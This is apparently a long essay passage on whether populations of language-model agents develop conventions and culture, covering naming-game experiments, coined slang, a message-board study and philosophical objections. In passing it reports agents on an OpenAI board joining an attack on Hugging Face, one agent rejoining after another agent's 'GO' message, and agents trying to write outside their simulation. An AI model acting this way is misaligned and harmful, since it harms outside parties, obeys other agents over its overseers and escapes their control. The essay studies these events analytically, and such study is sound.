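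The bias came from how agents reacted to failure. An agent almost always repeated its letter after one success and almost always switched after one failure. The asymmetry between the letters appeared after two failures. An agent that had chosen M when its partner chose Q, then Q when its partner chose M, returned to M 84.8% of the time. When the same two failures came in the opposite order, the agent returned to Q only 45.1% of the time. M therefore became slightly more common, so agents that chose it succeeded more often and kept choosing it.

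Flint Ashery and colleagues describe this as a collective bias that can arise without individual bias. That is true if "individual bias" means a preference in an agent's first choice. But their figures show that a single agent responds to certain histories in a biased way, so a researcher could detect the bias without a population by giving one agent invented memories. Asking isolated agents for their favourite letter is therefore too weak a baseline.

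Group size also matters. Suppose each agent independently favours M with a probability of 56.3%. By chance, Q will start with a majority about 23% of the time in a group of six, but only about 3% of the time in a group of 200. Some small groups may therefore settle on Q and others on M, while large groups nearly always choose M, even though the agents are identical.

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, by Flint, Aiello and colleagues, examines how the size of a population of agents affects its collective choices. According to a summary by NERDS, a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, interaction could amplify a bias, create one where there had been none, or lead a population to settle on the opposite of what each agent would choose alone. Two populations running the same model could reach opposite outcomes simply because one was larger.

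### How many dissenters overturn a convention

The most direct way to test whether agents follow a practice because others do is to change what the others do. Flint Ashery and colleagues started populations in which every agent remembered only matches on one letter. They then added a committed minority of agents that always chose the other letter. If the rest switched, their choices had depended on those of the agents they met.

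The populations switched once the minority was large enough, but the size needed varied widely. In a population of 48 Llama 3 agents, one agent (2%) was enough to overturn the weaker letter, which populations were less likely to choose when they started fresh. Overturning the stronger letter among Llama 2 agents took 67% of the population, a majority. An earlier experiment with people found a threshold of about 25%.

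Populations of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the weaker letter even with no committed agents present, although every agent had used it until then.

These thresholds partly reflect the set-up. For most models, the researchers counted a convention as overturned only if it changed within 30 population rounds, and a smaller minority might succeed with more time. The Llama 3 agents also remembered three encounters instead of five, so a few surprising meetings took up a larger share of their memory. The result shows that apparent unanimity is a poor guide to how firmly a population holds a convention, but it does not follow that one stubborn agent could rename every file in a real project, where the other agents would keep seeing the existing word in old file names and memory files.

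### Names that agents coin for themselves

Agents in the naming game choose from a list, but many practices that interest ethnographers involve words that nobody supplied. In *Lexical discovery in unknown environments orchestrated by Large Language Models* (Sendra-Arranz, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, 2026), agents invented words for artificial images of alien creatures, rocks and objects. In each round, a speaker chose an image and named it, and a hearer independently chose a word for it. Both then learned whether the words matched.

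The researchers ran 20 independent trials for each combination of group size and number of images. The number of words rose sharply at first, then fell as some words replaced others. Two agents naming three images took an average of 16 rounds to reach 95% consensus, and twenty agents naming ten images took 4,572. All the combinations eventually reached that level. But the researchers had given each agent a private store of words with numerical confidence scores, which helped determine when it gave up one word for another. The experiment shows that this design produces a shared vocabulary, but it is weaker evidence about agents that have only a language model and a memory file.

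Emergence, a company that develops AI agents, ran an experiment in a looser setting. Northeastern Global News' *AI agents are developing odd dialects humans struggle to follow* (2026) describes how the company placed ten agents in simulated towns that ran on models from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. A linguist at Northeastern University commented on the agents' jargon. In *A title that aged well*, Baronchelli (2026) explains that Emergence followed eight small populations over days and weeks, and that nobody told the agents to invent expressions or rewarded them for it.

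In one population that Baronchelli describes, agents came to call independent reviewers "cold hands". Elsewhere, agents used "the ledger remembers" to mean that an agent would face consequences for what it had done earlier. Agents soon used such phrases without explaining them, and modeled new phrases on some of them. Downes (2026), in a short commentary on the Northeastern report, quotes an Anthropic agent's description of "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time". An outsider would not understand this, but given the agents' meaning of "cold hands", it probably describes a paper that improved each time an independent reviewer looked at it.

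Downes also notes that agents adopted less slang when different models took part. Copies of one model may understand one another's odd phrases more readily, or they may each tend to produce the same phrases, and the difference between towns does not show which explanation is right.

In *AI agents in the wild spontaneously develop shared vocabularies*, Price, Baronchelli and colleagues (2026) looked for the same process on a much larger scale. They tracked newly coined names through 2,557,395 messages by 44,845 agents or accounts in eight simulated towns, 40 grid worlds and a public social network. The numbers of towns and grid worlds match Emergence's eight populations and the 40 runs of *TerraLingua*, so the study may partly re-examine the same records instead of adding new observations.

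Agents coined many names in every setting, but few of the names became shared. This is a useful correction to accounts built around memorable examples, because an observer who reports only "cold hands" leaves out all the coinages that went nowhere. Three things went with adoption:

- Agents were more likely to adopt names they had been exposed to.
- Adoption was highest close to the agent that coined the name.
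- Shorter names did better in the towns and on the social network.

The names that spread across a town within hours mostly referred to tools and proposals, which agents needed to mention to one another. When agents in one town tried to write outside their simulation, a burst of new names followed.

One would expect these patterns if agents learned names from one another, but they are only associations and may have other causes. Agents close to whoever coined a name may also work on the same project, which gives them more reason to use it. On a public network, a person may have written the first post that contains the name, a known problem on Moltbook. To measure adoption, researchers should at least check that an agent had the name in its prompt before first using it, and compare that agent with similar agents that had not seen the name.

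Price and colleagues therefore ran follow-up experiments in which they gave agents objects with no distinguishing features. The agents introduced labels anyway, and independent populations settled on different conventions. This is the most important result on whether agents develop conventions of their own. Many agents might separately think of the same useful description, but these objects had no distinguishing features to describe. The difference between populations is also evidence that a fixed preference in the model did not determine the label.

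### Whether agents will talk at all

A convention can spread only if agents pay attention to one another, and most experiments guarantee this by making them interact. Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*, made interaction optional. They took two predictions from work on how people learn from others. The first was that agents would seek more information from peers when learning alone is difficult, provided the peers have something to offer. The second was that agents would exchange more when they discover they have tasks in common.

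Each run had five copies of one model. Every agent had to predict the outputs of eight hidden mathematical functions, and could test only a limited number of inputs for each. Its score for a function was 1 / (1 + MSE), where MSE is the mean squared error of its predictions on new inputs. Always guessing zero scored about 0.5, and perfect predictions scored 1. In one condition, agents worked alone. In the other, they learned from the prompt that a message board was available, but the prompt contained no mention of other agents and no instruction to cooperate.

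The team tested 13 models with eight queries per function. At this stage all five agents in a run had the same eight functions, although they weren't told this. The table gives results for five of the models.

| Model | Average score alone | Messages per run | Gain in score with the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.504 | 0 | 0.010 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.582 | 7.1 | 0.023 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.629 | About 29 | 0.314 |
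| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.652 | 27.7 | 0.113 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.679 | 35.4 | 0.104 |

Models that did better alone tended to post more, with some clear exceptions. Claude Fable 5.1 scored only slightly below Argon when working alone, but posted just five or so messages per run. Three other Claude models posted nothing. Only Argon, Sol and Astra gained much from the board. Argon sent fewer messages than Astra but improved three times as much, apparently because its agents planned which inputs to test before they had used up their queries. Astra's agents more often shared results after their queries were gone. This explanation rests on a few transcripts and on message labels that Astra assigned and no human checked.

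The team then varied the number of queries and the number of shared functions for five models. Luna never posted. The other four models posted more on average when agents shared functions, which fits the prediction about common tasks fairly well, though the statistical support was strongest for Astra and Sol. With 16 queries per function, Sol's agents posted about the same number of messages before first reading a colleague's post whether or not they shared functions (3.6 and 3.4 per run). Afterwards, they posted 31.8 messages if they shared all their functions and 7.7 if they shared none. They seem to have kept posting when they found their colleagues' information useful.

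The results only partly supported the prediction about difficult learning. Terra and Fable posted more when they had fewer queries, as predicted. Sol and Astra posted most at eight and 16 queries, and less at four, when learning alone was hardest. Eichhorn and colleagues point out that a small query allowance also left each agent's peers with less to share. An experiment that gave only one agent a small allowance would separate the effect of that agent's need for information from the effect of how much its peers had to share.

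A further test removed the board and left agents only a request for data in a shared folder, signed by a fictitious "Agent 006". Sol and Astra wrote replies in every run with four or eight queries per function. Luna wrote none, although 149 of its 150 agents encountered the request. When the folder was empty, no agent of any model tried to start a conversation. The agents' instructions told them to inspect every file in their workspace, so finding the request took no initiative. The experiment shows that some models will readily join an exchange that seems to have begun, but not how often they would start one themselves.

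None of this shows that a convention formed, because each run started afresh and the researchers did not track whether groups developed different formats or words. But it does identify a condition that other experiments take for granted, which is that agents write to each other at all. Luna agents with a message board might never develop a shared vocabulary if none of them writes on it.

### An invented experiment with twenty folders

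These designs can be combined, as in a test of the "harbour" habit. Suppose a researcher sets up 20 folders of spreadsheets with six agents in each. All the agents have the same model, instructions and tools, and no group can see another's folder. Another 120 agents each maintain a folder alone. After two weeks, the researcher records the word each agent puts on finished files. The table shows the lone agents' choices and two possible results for the groups, assuming every group is unanimous.

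| Word | Lone agents | Groups: scattered result | Groups: uniform result |
|---|---|---|---|
| final | 60% | 8 | 20 |
| done | 20% | 5 | 0 |
| locked | 10% | 4 | 0 |
| complete | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| harbour | 0% | 3 | 0 |

If agents in a group ignored one another and chose as lone agents do, the probability that all six would match is

0.6⁶ + 0.2⁶ + 0.1⁶ + 0.1⁶ ≈ 0.047

About one group in 20 would be unanimous by chance, so 20 unanimous groups are strong evidence that members influenced one another, whichever words they chose.

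The scattered result also rules out the shared model and instructions as the reason one group settled on "done" and another on "locked". Small differences early in each folder's history are a more likely cause. Differences between groups would be weak evidence of conventions if the agents within each group didn't agree, since agents choosing at random would also produce a variety of words.

Even then, agents may have learned "harbour" from one another and now keep using it only because of a line in their own memory files. To find out, the researcher can copy one of the "harbour" groups and replace five of the six agents in the copy with agents that always write "done". If the sixth switches to "done" while its counterpart in the original group does not, it was following the others. If it keeps writing "harbour", the researcher can remove the line from its memory file and repeat the test.

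All 20 groups settled on "final", the word lone agents already favoured. The groups may merely have expressed this preference, but their uniformity does not prove it, because interaction could also have produced the same result. If lone agents had instead split evenly between "final" and "done", and each group had been equally likely to end up with either word, the chance of all 20 settling on "final" would have been 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. If all 20 had still done so, something in the interaction must have favoured "final". The agents might have reacted unevenly to failed matches, as those choosing between Q and M did, or "final" might have caused fewer editing accidents, so that every group gradually moved towards it.

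To find out where a shared word comes from, a researcher can give agents working alone folders with invented histories in which absent colleagues have used various words. Running groups of different sizes would also help, because a slight bias can decide the outcome in nearly all large groups even if it often doesn't in small ones.

The researcher can also test whether "done" was a real alternative by starting 20 new groups in folders where every existing file already says "done". If the groups drift back to "final", as the Llama 3.1 populations did to their stronger letter, "done" was not stable for these agents. If they keep "done", it is a second workable convention that the uniform result did not reveal. Anagnou and Salge would not count "done" as an alternative, because they require that populations reach the alternative from similar starting conditions. By the lighter definition, "final"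 is still a convention, since "done" would have served as well once everyone used it. For someone who may want to change a group's practice, it is more useful to know that the alternative would last than that the group would have found it unaided.

### Finding a candidate and testing its cause

A researcher has to know about "cold hands" before testing it, and nobody would have put the phrase on a list of ten options. By observing agents, researchers can find phrases like this and the circumstances in which agents use them. They can also learn what to hold constant in an experiment. A test of "cold hands" would need work to review and colleagues who had not taken part in it, because the phrase would have little use in a game of matching letters.

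The experiment can then test possible causes that the original record leaves open. The town's agents coined a burst of names when they tried to write outside their simulation, but this happened only once, and they may have coined them for some other reason. A researcher could run 20 similar towns, offer the agents in 10 of them an apparent route out, and compare how many names each group coins and adopts. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026) introduces GlossoGen, a platform for experiments on how populations of agents develop ways of communicating.

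Results from a new population can also change how researchers interpret an old one. Agents on OpenAI's message board used HOLD to ask others to leave something alone. In one of the runs that Eichhorn and colleagues describe, an Argon agent asked its peers to "HOLD your queries", and they waited. Argon is a Google model, and its agents had no access to that board. The capitalised word probably comes from text that both companies' models learned from, so its use on the board is weak evidence that agents there developed it as a signal of their own. Testing the separate question of whether they obeyed it because others did would require a population in which some agents ignore it.

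## The objection that only living creatures have culture

An experiment can establish that agents follow a practice because others do, and someone may accept the result and still deny that the agents have culture. Pillay (2026), in *AI Is Developing a Culture of Its Own. That Could Be Dangerous*, told readers of TIME magazine after the attack on Hugging Face that researchers were confronting "AI systems developing cultures of their own". In an essay about Moltbook, Engelsberg Ideas' *Moltbook’s new society* noted that people have long understood culture as something humans make together, and have rarely asked whether it needs humans at its centre. The living-creatures objection makes a wider claim, that culture needs living beings, whether or not they are human. It has four premises:

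1. Culture consists of shared meanings.
2. Meanings exist only for beings to whom things matter.
3. Things matter only to living beings.
4. AI agents are not alive.

If all four claims are true, no group of agents has a culture, however many names and rules its members share. "Shared" here has to mean shared by the members themselves. Drivers share an understanding of what road signs mean, for example, but that doesn't give the signs a culture.

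This version of the argument is reconstructed from parts that anthropologists, philosophers and a neuroscientist have defended, mostly while writing about organisms, forests, consciousness or AI in general. Bruce Kapferer, an Australian anthropologist, comes close to the whole objection in a 2026 editorial for *Anthropology Today*. *anthropologist Kapferer on AI* (McCarty, 2026) quotes the editorial at length. Kapferer studied Sinhalese healing rituals and thinks they reveal the "autopoietic, or self-producing, character of human intelligence". He argues that taking part in a ritual with their bodies changes people and their relationships, and that AI cannot achieve this because it processes information without taking part in anything.

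Kapferer's subject is intelligence more than culture, and he does not discuss groups of agents. He also thinks the gap between AI and human intelligence can be closed, "though not crossed", by building machines that work with human participants. On that view, a mixed group of people and agents would be a better candidate for culture than the agents on OpenAI's message board.

### Meaning, information and skill

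The claim that culture consists of shared meanings comes from Geertz. Anyone who prefers the broad sense of culture can answer the objection by rejecting that claim, because a habit can spread by learning and persist whether or not the learners are alive. The philosopher Grant Ramsey does this in *The culture of bees and the AI apocalypse*, defining culture as information that passes between individuals or groups and produces a lasting change in behaviour, "whether we are talking about humans, bees, or bots". To the complaint that this leaves out meaning and identity, Ramsey replies that rich human meanings depend on transmitted information just as the varied plants of a forest all depend on cellulose.

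The comparison to cellulose leaves room for the objection, because a heap of cellulose is not a forest. An anthropologist could agree that agents have the raw material of culture but deny that they have built anything from it.

Some anthropologists start from transmission. In *The Age of Cultured Machines*, Thomas and Veldhuis asked whether social learning among robots might be the beginning of a robot culture. In their example, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology taught multi-step tasks to Optimus, a small wheeled bomb-disposal robot. Her team then used software to transfer what Optimus had learned to Atlas, a six-foot, two-legged robot, which could do the same tasks while keeping its balance. Thomas and Veldhuis point out that the transfer needed a great deal of human help. The agents on OpenAI's board copied one another's mailboxes without anyone arranging it, so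 they fit the idea of independent social learning better than the robots did.

Tim Ingold, another anthropologist, rejects the idea that culture passes from one head to the next. In *The Perception of the Environment* (2000), he argues that novices develop skills in their own bodies by practising alongside skilled people, who direct the novices' attention to what matters. On this view, culture is an activity of organisms in an environment, so it involves life from the start. AIthropology Lab's *The machine, language and mud* (2026) summarises the abstract of a lecture that Ingold planned for November 2026. In the abstract, Ingold traces "culture" to the Latin *colere* and an older sense of tending life so that it can flourish. He describes being human as forming one's life together with other people's. The abstract does not mention AI.

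The old sense of "culture" as tending life does not settle how people should use the word now. That sense would rule out agents taking part in culture on their own account, without any argument about meaning. Ingold's account of skill is a better reason to hesitate to say that agents have culture. An agent that learns the board's rules acquires nothing like a potter's trained hands, because what it has learned is in text that it must read again. This is a real difference between agents and people, but anyone making the objection would still have to explain why a practice that depends on notes cannot be cultural.

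### Kroeber, Sapir and the carriers of culture

An older dispute was about whether culture is anything more than what its members think and do. In *The Superorganic* (1917), the anthropologist Alfred Kroeber argued that culture forms its own level above biology. He imagined someone raising two ant eggs after every other ant had died. Ant society would return in full, because ants inherit it. But a few hundred human infants who grew up on an island without adults would have no arts, fire or religion, because people have to learn these from others.

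Kroeber's test separates two kinds of behaviour in agents. Suppose someone deletes every message and memory file in a population of agents and restarts it with the same model. The agents will still write fluent English and may well form committees, because they acquired these habits in training, much as ants inherit theirs. But they will probably not reinvent the name "harbour" for a finished spreadsheet. On this test, the names and rules that a group worked out for itself resemble human culture, and the agents' general habits resemble instinct, even though those habits originally came from human writing.

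Kroeber also pointed to discoveries that several people made at about the same time. Three botanists, for example, independently rediscovered Mendel's laws of heredity in 1900. He took such cases as evidence that inventions depend more on the state of a culture than on any one genius. Two agents on OpenAI's board invented mailboxes five hours apart, apparently independently, which fits the same pattern. But the agents shared much of their training, which could also explain why they had the same idea.

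None of this shows that culture can exist without life. Kroeber wanted to stop people from explaining culture by heredity, and he assumed that the carriers of culture were alive. Even if their biology does not determine what their culture contains, they may still need it to have a culture at all.

Edward Sapir, a linguist and anthropologist, replied in the same year with *Do We Need a "Superorganic"?* He argued that individuals do all the thinking and acting, and that anthropologists select part of this activity and call it culture. In 1932 he located culture in the interactions of particular individuals and in the world of meanings that each may draw from them. An ethnographer of agents can study the interactions closely. On OpenAI's board, it mattered greatly which agent, PHASEONE[big], was handing out assignments. But the objection that only living creatures have culture denies that PHASEONE[big]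 drew a world of meanings from these exchanges, so Sapir's view brings the argument back to the individual agent.

### Signals and significance

The philosopher Evan Thompson's *Mind in Life* (2007) uses a simple example to tie meaning to beings for whom something matters. Some bacteria swim towards higher concentrations of sugar. Sugar is food for a bacterium because the bacterium needs it to keep itself going. A chemist could list every property of the sugar molecule and would not find "food" among them. Thompson calls it sense-making when an organism gives its surroundings a significance that they lack without it.

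In *How Forests Think* (2013), the anthropologist Eduardo Kohn argues that all living things interpret signs and that only living things do. The book draws on his fieldwork with Runa villagers in the Ecuadorian Amazon and on Charles Peirce's theory of signs. Peirce distinguished icons, which resemble what they stand for; indices, which have a real connection with it; and symbols, which depend on convention. In one of Kohn's examples, hunters fell a palm tree to scare a woolly monkey out of hiding, and the monkey interprets the crash as an index of danger without language.

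Kohn extends representation to all life, but he does not say that all living things have culture, and he regards symbols as distinctively human. Agents fit this account awkwardly because they handle symbols fluently without the living use of simpler signs from which, according to Kohn, symbols develop. They also seem to use indices. For example, when their working environments kept restarting, agents on OpenAI's board first took this as a sign that memory was short. Kohn would ask whether the restarts were a sign *for* the agents or only an input that changed their output.

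Other philosophers think meaning requires much less. Lewis, whose account of convention requires people to have preferences, also used it to explain signals. Paul Revere and the sexton of a Boston church agreed that one lantern would mean the British were coming by land and two would mean by sea. The lanterns had these meanings because of how the sexton used them and how Revere would respond. In *Signals* (2010), Brian Skyrms dropped the requirement of preferences and deliberate agreement. He showed that players can develop working signals merely by repeating what has succeeded before. On this view, "harbour" means "do not edit" once agents regularly use it and respond to it in that way.

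The premise is therefore false for signals, but it is more plausible for significance, the sense in which a wedding or a ruined harvest means something to people. "Poisoned" worked as a signal on OpenAI's board, since agents used it to decide whom to warn and whom to press into risky experiments. Whether being poisoned was also a misfortune for an agent depends on whether anything can matter to an agent. Geertz's webs are webs of significance, so an account of meaning like Skyrms's would not by itself show that agents have culture in the narrow sense.

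### Whether things matter only to the living

The philosopher Hans Jonas gave the classic argument for this premise in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). Unlike a stone, which continues to exist without doing anything, an organism must keep taking in matter and getting rid of waste, so its survival always depends on what it does. Jonas thought that concern begins with this dependence. He used the argument against scientists who had described a target-seeking torpedo as purposeful because it corrects its own course. In his view, the torpedo has nothing to gain from a hit, and the purpose belongs to the people who fired it.

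A candle flame is also precarious, since it takes in matter and can go out, but nothing matters to it. Thompson therefore adds that an organism produces and maintains its own parts and boundary. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo (2005) adds that it must detect when it is approaching its limits and act to move away from them. Without this ability, it would either exist or not exist, and no situation could be better or worse for it. These conditions exclude flames, but they describe functions, and a machine might one day perform functions like these without being made of cells.

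The neuroscientist Anil Seth (2026) also supports the premise in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, arguing that consciousness is "more likely a property of life than of computation". If things can matter only to a being that feels something, this is a reason to think that nothing matters to an agent. But Seth's claim is about likelihood, so it can support the conclusion that agents probably have no culture in the narrow sense, but not that they cannot have one.

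Agents do face limits that resemble an organism's.

| Limit | What an agent can do about it | Difference from an organism |
|---|---|---|
| Computing budget on OpenAI's board | Use it sparingly or pass notes to a successor | The run ends whether the agent succeeds or fails |
| Energy in a simulated world | Find food or steal it from others | An agent's "death" leaves the model and computer unchanged |
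| Token price in the game Spore.fun | Persuade others to buy its token | People maintain the machines and the market |

The budget is the least convincing of the three. An animal that finds food can go on living, but an agent that solved its task on OpenAI's board handed in its answer and shut down. Agents did write about their budgets as worth keeping. KAM1196A, for instance, expressed reluctance to throw away what remained. Writing this may have influenced what the agent did, but a character in its position would also say it, so it is weak evidence that anything mattered to the agent.

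The simulated world is closer to Jonas's description, because agents there last only as long as they keep finding energy, up to a fixed maximum age. Their conduct is mixed evidence. When the prompt gave only the rules of the world, populations lasted nearly as long on average as in the core version, so the agents evidently didn't need to be told to look for food. They may have inferred the aim from the rules, or learned it from text written by people, who had to eat. But when a prompt urged them to create, they neglected food and soon died out.

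People also starve themselves for a cause, so neglecting food does not prove that an agent has nothing at stake. But a hunger striker continues to feel a bodily urge to eat. The agent had nothing comparable to counter its instruction to create, apart from a falling number in its prompt.

Defenders of the objection can say that all these limits only imitate stakes. The philosopher John Searle pointed out that simulating a rainstorm on a computer leaves nobody wet, and simulated hunger might likewise leave nobody hungry. But the comparison fails for some processes, since a computer that simulates addition really does add. The main disagreement behind this premise is whether having something at stake is more like rain or more like addition. If it means regulating oneself to stay within limits, some agents already have a simple form of it. If it requires metabolism or feeling, they may have none,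 and an observer could not settle the question by reading their transcripts.

### Whether agents are alive

Few people think agents are alive, but William Haseltine (2026) argues in *A New Form Of Life* that AI is alive by "any working definition that draws on biology rather than philosophy or religion". This is too strong. NASA has long used a definition of life as a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution. Agents don't meet it, because they are software, and people supply their electricity, repair their computers and decide which models to copy.

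Counting agents as alive by some looser definition would not help much, because "alive" has to mean the same thing throughout the objection. For Jonas, a living being must work to stay in existence, and software could evolve and copy itself without being precarious in that way. Haseltine would need to show that agents are alive in the sense that makes things matter.

An agent's dependence on people does not settle the question either, since human infants also depend on others. But an agent's independence is easy to exaggerate. Cearns notes that robots that seem to walk about and make their own decisions look different in storage or under repair, when the labour and equipment behind them are visible. Even a dependent infant breathes and digests for itself, whereas an agent does nothing equivalent to keep its hardware running.

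The objection also relies on a division between living and lifeless things that not all societies draw in the same way. According to AIthropology Lab, an October 2026 essay on animality by the French anthropologist Philippe Descola contrasts the modern Western view, which he calls naturalism, with Amazonian animism, in which plants, animals and spirits all have an inner life. Someone who grants an inner life to spirits may not accept that only organisms have one.

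Descola does not grant one to machines. He calls AI something like an experimental verification of naturalism, because a machine can now imitate what was supposed to make human minds special. He concludes that humans are no longer morally or cognitively unique, though he admits that AI is outside his expertise. An imitation could show that a performance doesn't require a human, but not that it means anything to the machine.

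### How the claim that only humans have culture fared

Evidence from animals has made it hard to defend the older view that only humans have culture. Animal Culture Observatory, which develops tools for studying animal communication, lists some of the main findings, each of which weakened a different reason for doubting that animals have culture.

| Year | Animals | Finding | What it added |
|---|---|---|---|
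| 1965 | Japanese macaques | A young female called Imo washed potatoes, and the habit spread through her troop | A known inventor |
| 1999 | Chimpanzees | Communities differed in 39 behaviours that neither genes nor ecology explained | Many local traditions |
| 2015 | Great tits | A foraging technique persisted across generations although another worked equally well | Conformity to an arbitrary choice |
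| 2024 | Bumblebees | Bees learned a two-step puzzle from trained bees, though untrained bees almost never solved it | A skill beyond what one animal discovers alone |

The title of the 1965 macaque paper called potato-washing "pre-cultural", while the title of the 1999 chimpanzee paper used the plural "cultures". This shift came partly from new evidence and partly from researchers adopting a definition based on social learning, which animals could meet. Someone who insists on Geertz's definition can accept every finding in the table and still doubt that a bumblebee has culture.

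Institutions have been slower to recognize animal culture. In *Animals Have Culture, Too*, Huling (2026) complains that UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural agency, lists about 800 living traditions as intangible heritage, including grass-mowing competitions in Bosnia, but none that belongs to an animal. Huling's examples of animal culture include bighorn sheep that ecologists moved to the Rocky Mountains. These sheep did not know the local migration routes. A few learned them by following resident sheep, while the rest did not try to migrate.

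Ramsey sees this history as a reason to expect culture in machines too. In one experiment, researchers taught a bumblebee to reach nectar by pushing either a blue tab anticlockwise or a red tab clockwise, and the bee's solution then spread to others. When they trained two bees, one for each solution, chance determined which solution became dominant. Independent groups of agents that settle on different labels show much the same pattern. If that pattern is enough for culture in bees, Ramsey can fairly ask why it should not be enough in agents.

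But the animals in the table are all alive, so while their history refutes the claim that only humans have culture, it is consistent with the claim that only living creatures do. A defender of Jonas would say that these traditions mattered to the animals because they had bodies to feed. The newcomers could miss out on food by not migrating, and the bees drank the nectar.

The history is also a poor guide to how the living-creatures objection will fare. Earlier sceptics usually named an ability that animals supposedly lacked, such as learning from others or building on what others had learned, and researchers could look for it. Agents can pass such tests too. But according to the living-creatures objection, the members of a culture must be alive, so better performance by agents would not refute it.

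### The objection that the culture is ours

A different argument does not depend on whether agents are alive. In *AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture*, an essay first published in the *Economist*, Shalizi and Farrell (2026) accept that agents do remarkable things but attribute these to the human culture stored in their models. They borrow a distinction from the historian Jacques Barzun between intelligence, which is restless and produces new ideas, and intellect, the stock of knowledge that people have fixed in writing. They combine it with Albert Lord's study of Yugoslav bards in the 1930s. The bards could recite epics for hours or days without having memorised them. They recombined stock characters, formulas and scenes, so no two performances were the same.

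Shalizi and Farrell argue that a language model compresses an enormous amount of text into patterns that it can recombine in much this way. An agent also has tools, so it can act on the world as it continues the story, and the results go into the next part. During the attack on Hugging Face, one agent had apparently paused when it realised what it was taking part in. It then read a message from another agent with the word "GO" and a six-minute deadline. "Wow crucial. GO authorisation arrived!" it wrote, and it rejoined the attack. Shalizi and Farrell think the message moved the agent onto a different narrative track.

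That is a plausible reading, but the episode also looks like an agent following a rule about who may authorise what. If "GO" works because of the many stories about missions, it should have much the same effect on an agent that has never seen the board. If it works because of the board's rules, its effect should depend on who sent it and on what the agent has seen colleagues do.

Other evidence partly supports Shalizi and Farrell. The board's use of HOLD, for instance, probably came from the agents' training. But stored text alone does not explain why separate populations have settled on different names for objects with no distinguishing features. Human writing supplied the possible names, and which one each group adopted depended on something in its own history.

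The comparison with the bards also counts against the objection. The singers inherited their heroes and formulas, but nobody concludes that the tradition was not theirs. Everyone who has a culture received most of it from other people. Shalizi and Farrell therefore need another difference between a bard and an agent. If the difference is that the bard was alive and cared about the song, they are making the living-creatures objection again. If it is that agents never add anything of their own, the diverging names are evidence against it.

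Shalizi took a harder line before writing about agents with Farrell. In a post signed with his initials, *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (CRS, 2025), he compared language models to library card catalogues, which put readers in touch with other people's work. He argued that the models have no beliefs or desires, and lack goals even in the sense that a thermostat has them. This may be right about a model that produces one piece of text, but an agent runs in a loop, compares the result of each action with its aim and tries again, so it has at least the kind of feedback a thermostat has. Shalizi and Farrell's own description of agents includes this loop.

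Their argument is most useful as a rule about evidence. Before attributing a custom to a group of agents, an observer should look for it in human writing. A custom that comes from human writing may still spread among agents and change what they do, but the observer can learn more from its content about people than about the group.

### The dispute over "civilization"

The argument became public in late August and September 2026, after OpenAI and the METR and Redwood investigators published their reports on the message board. The OpenAI researcher known as roon said that the agents had formed a "civilization". The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in his essay *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations* that three secret civilizations arose over three months, each from the remains of the last. The Korea Times' *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* (2026) points out that neither report used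 the word "civilization".

It also objects to Patel's speculation about the frustration that agents "felt", and to calling the end of a run a "death". Axios' *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI* (2026) collected further examples, including "brave comrades" and an AI "delighted" by an "underground brotherhood". All these phrases imply that events mattered to the agents, so although the participants argued about vocabulary, their dispute was partly about the premise that Jonas defended. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) used more neutral wording, writing that the agents had "built an organization". The record of assignments and coordinators supports that description without any claim about feelings.

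In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport answered Patel by describing the loop of prompts and actions that runs an agent. He raised the usual doubts about reasoning traces and warned that models trained on science fiction tend to write like rogue AIs when a prompt reminds them that they are AI. He concluded that presenting selected traces as the thoughts of a unified, malicious being "borders on research malpractice".

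Newport at first explained the swarm as a way of managing long prompts, in which one loop hands parts of its task to secondary loops. On 1 September he corrected this, saying that OpenAI had run many hundreds of independent loops, which had begun to leave messages for one another. The correction matters for the question of culture because it describes a population whose members could learn from one another, rather than a few programs dividing up their own work. Newport called the messages the most unexpected part of the incident, though he added that they were less surprising because OpenAI had reportedly tuned the model for cooperation.

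His warnings count against Patel's talk of feelings and conspiracies, but not against culture in the broad sense, which requires neither feelings nor a unified mind. Describing the loop does not rule out culture in agents, just as describing nerve cells does not rule it out in people.

Rao describes the two extremes of the dispute as an early machine civilization and an ordinary security failure caused by exposed credentials and a badly isolated test. The two are partly compatible, because the security failure explains how agents could reach the board but not what they did there. But "civilization" usually suggests cities, institutions and many generations, which is far more than a few months of messages. Tylor's 1871 definition treated "culture" and "civilization" as the same thing, so he could have used the word more modestly. Even in that sense, Patel's succession of civilizations depends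 on whether agents on each board learned from what earlier ones had left behind, since boards that each began afresh would show only repeated invention.

### Which premises carry the weight

The objection depends mainly on the claims that culture consists of shared meanings and that things matter only to living creatures. It also claims that agents are not alive, which is fairly secure, and that something can have meaning only if it matters to someone. This last claim is true if "meaning" is defined as significance, but false if it is defined as what a signal conveys.

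The argument that agents cannot have culture depends on the narrow sense of the word and on Jonas, or someone like him, being right about life. It does not require disputing any transcript or experiment. People who say that agents already have culture must rely on the broad sense, and OpenAI's message board is good evidence for culture in that sense. To claim culture in the narrow sense too, they would have to show that something can matter to an agent, which shared vocabulary is not enough to establish. Neither side has established enough to justify the term "civilization".

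The objection would be hardest to maintain for a population of agents that had to earn its own computing power, repair the machines it ran on and act whenever it came close to failure. Those agents would have no cells or metabolism, but they would be precarious in much the way Jonas described. Accepting that things mattered to them would mean conceding that the requirement was precariousness rather than life. Anyone who still denied that anything mattered to them would have to explain what living matter adds.

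## What the objection does and does not change for AI safety

Even if the living-creatures objection is right and no group of agents has a culture, it does not follow that people who work on safety can ignore the names and rules agents share. That would follow only if conventions that don't belong to a culture in the narrow sense could do no harm.

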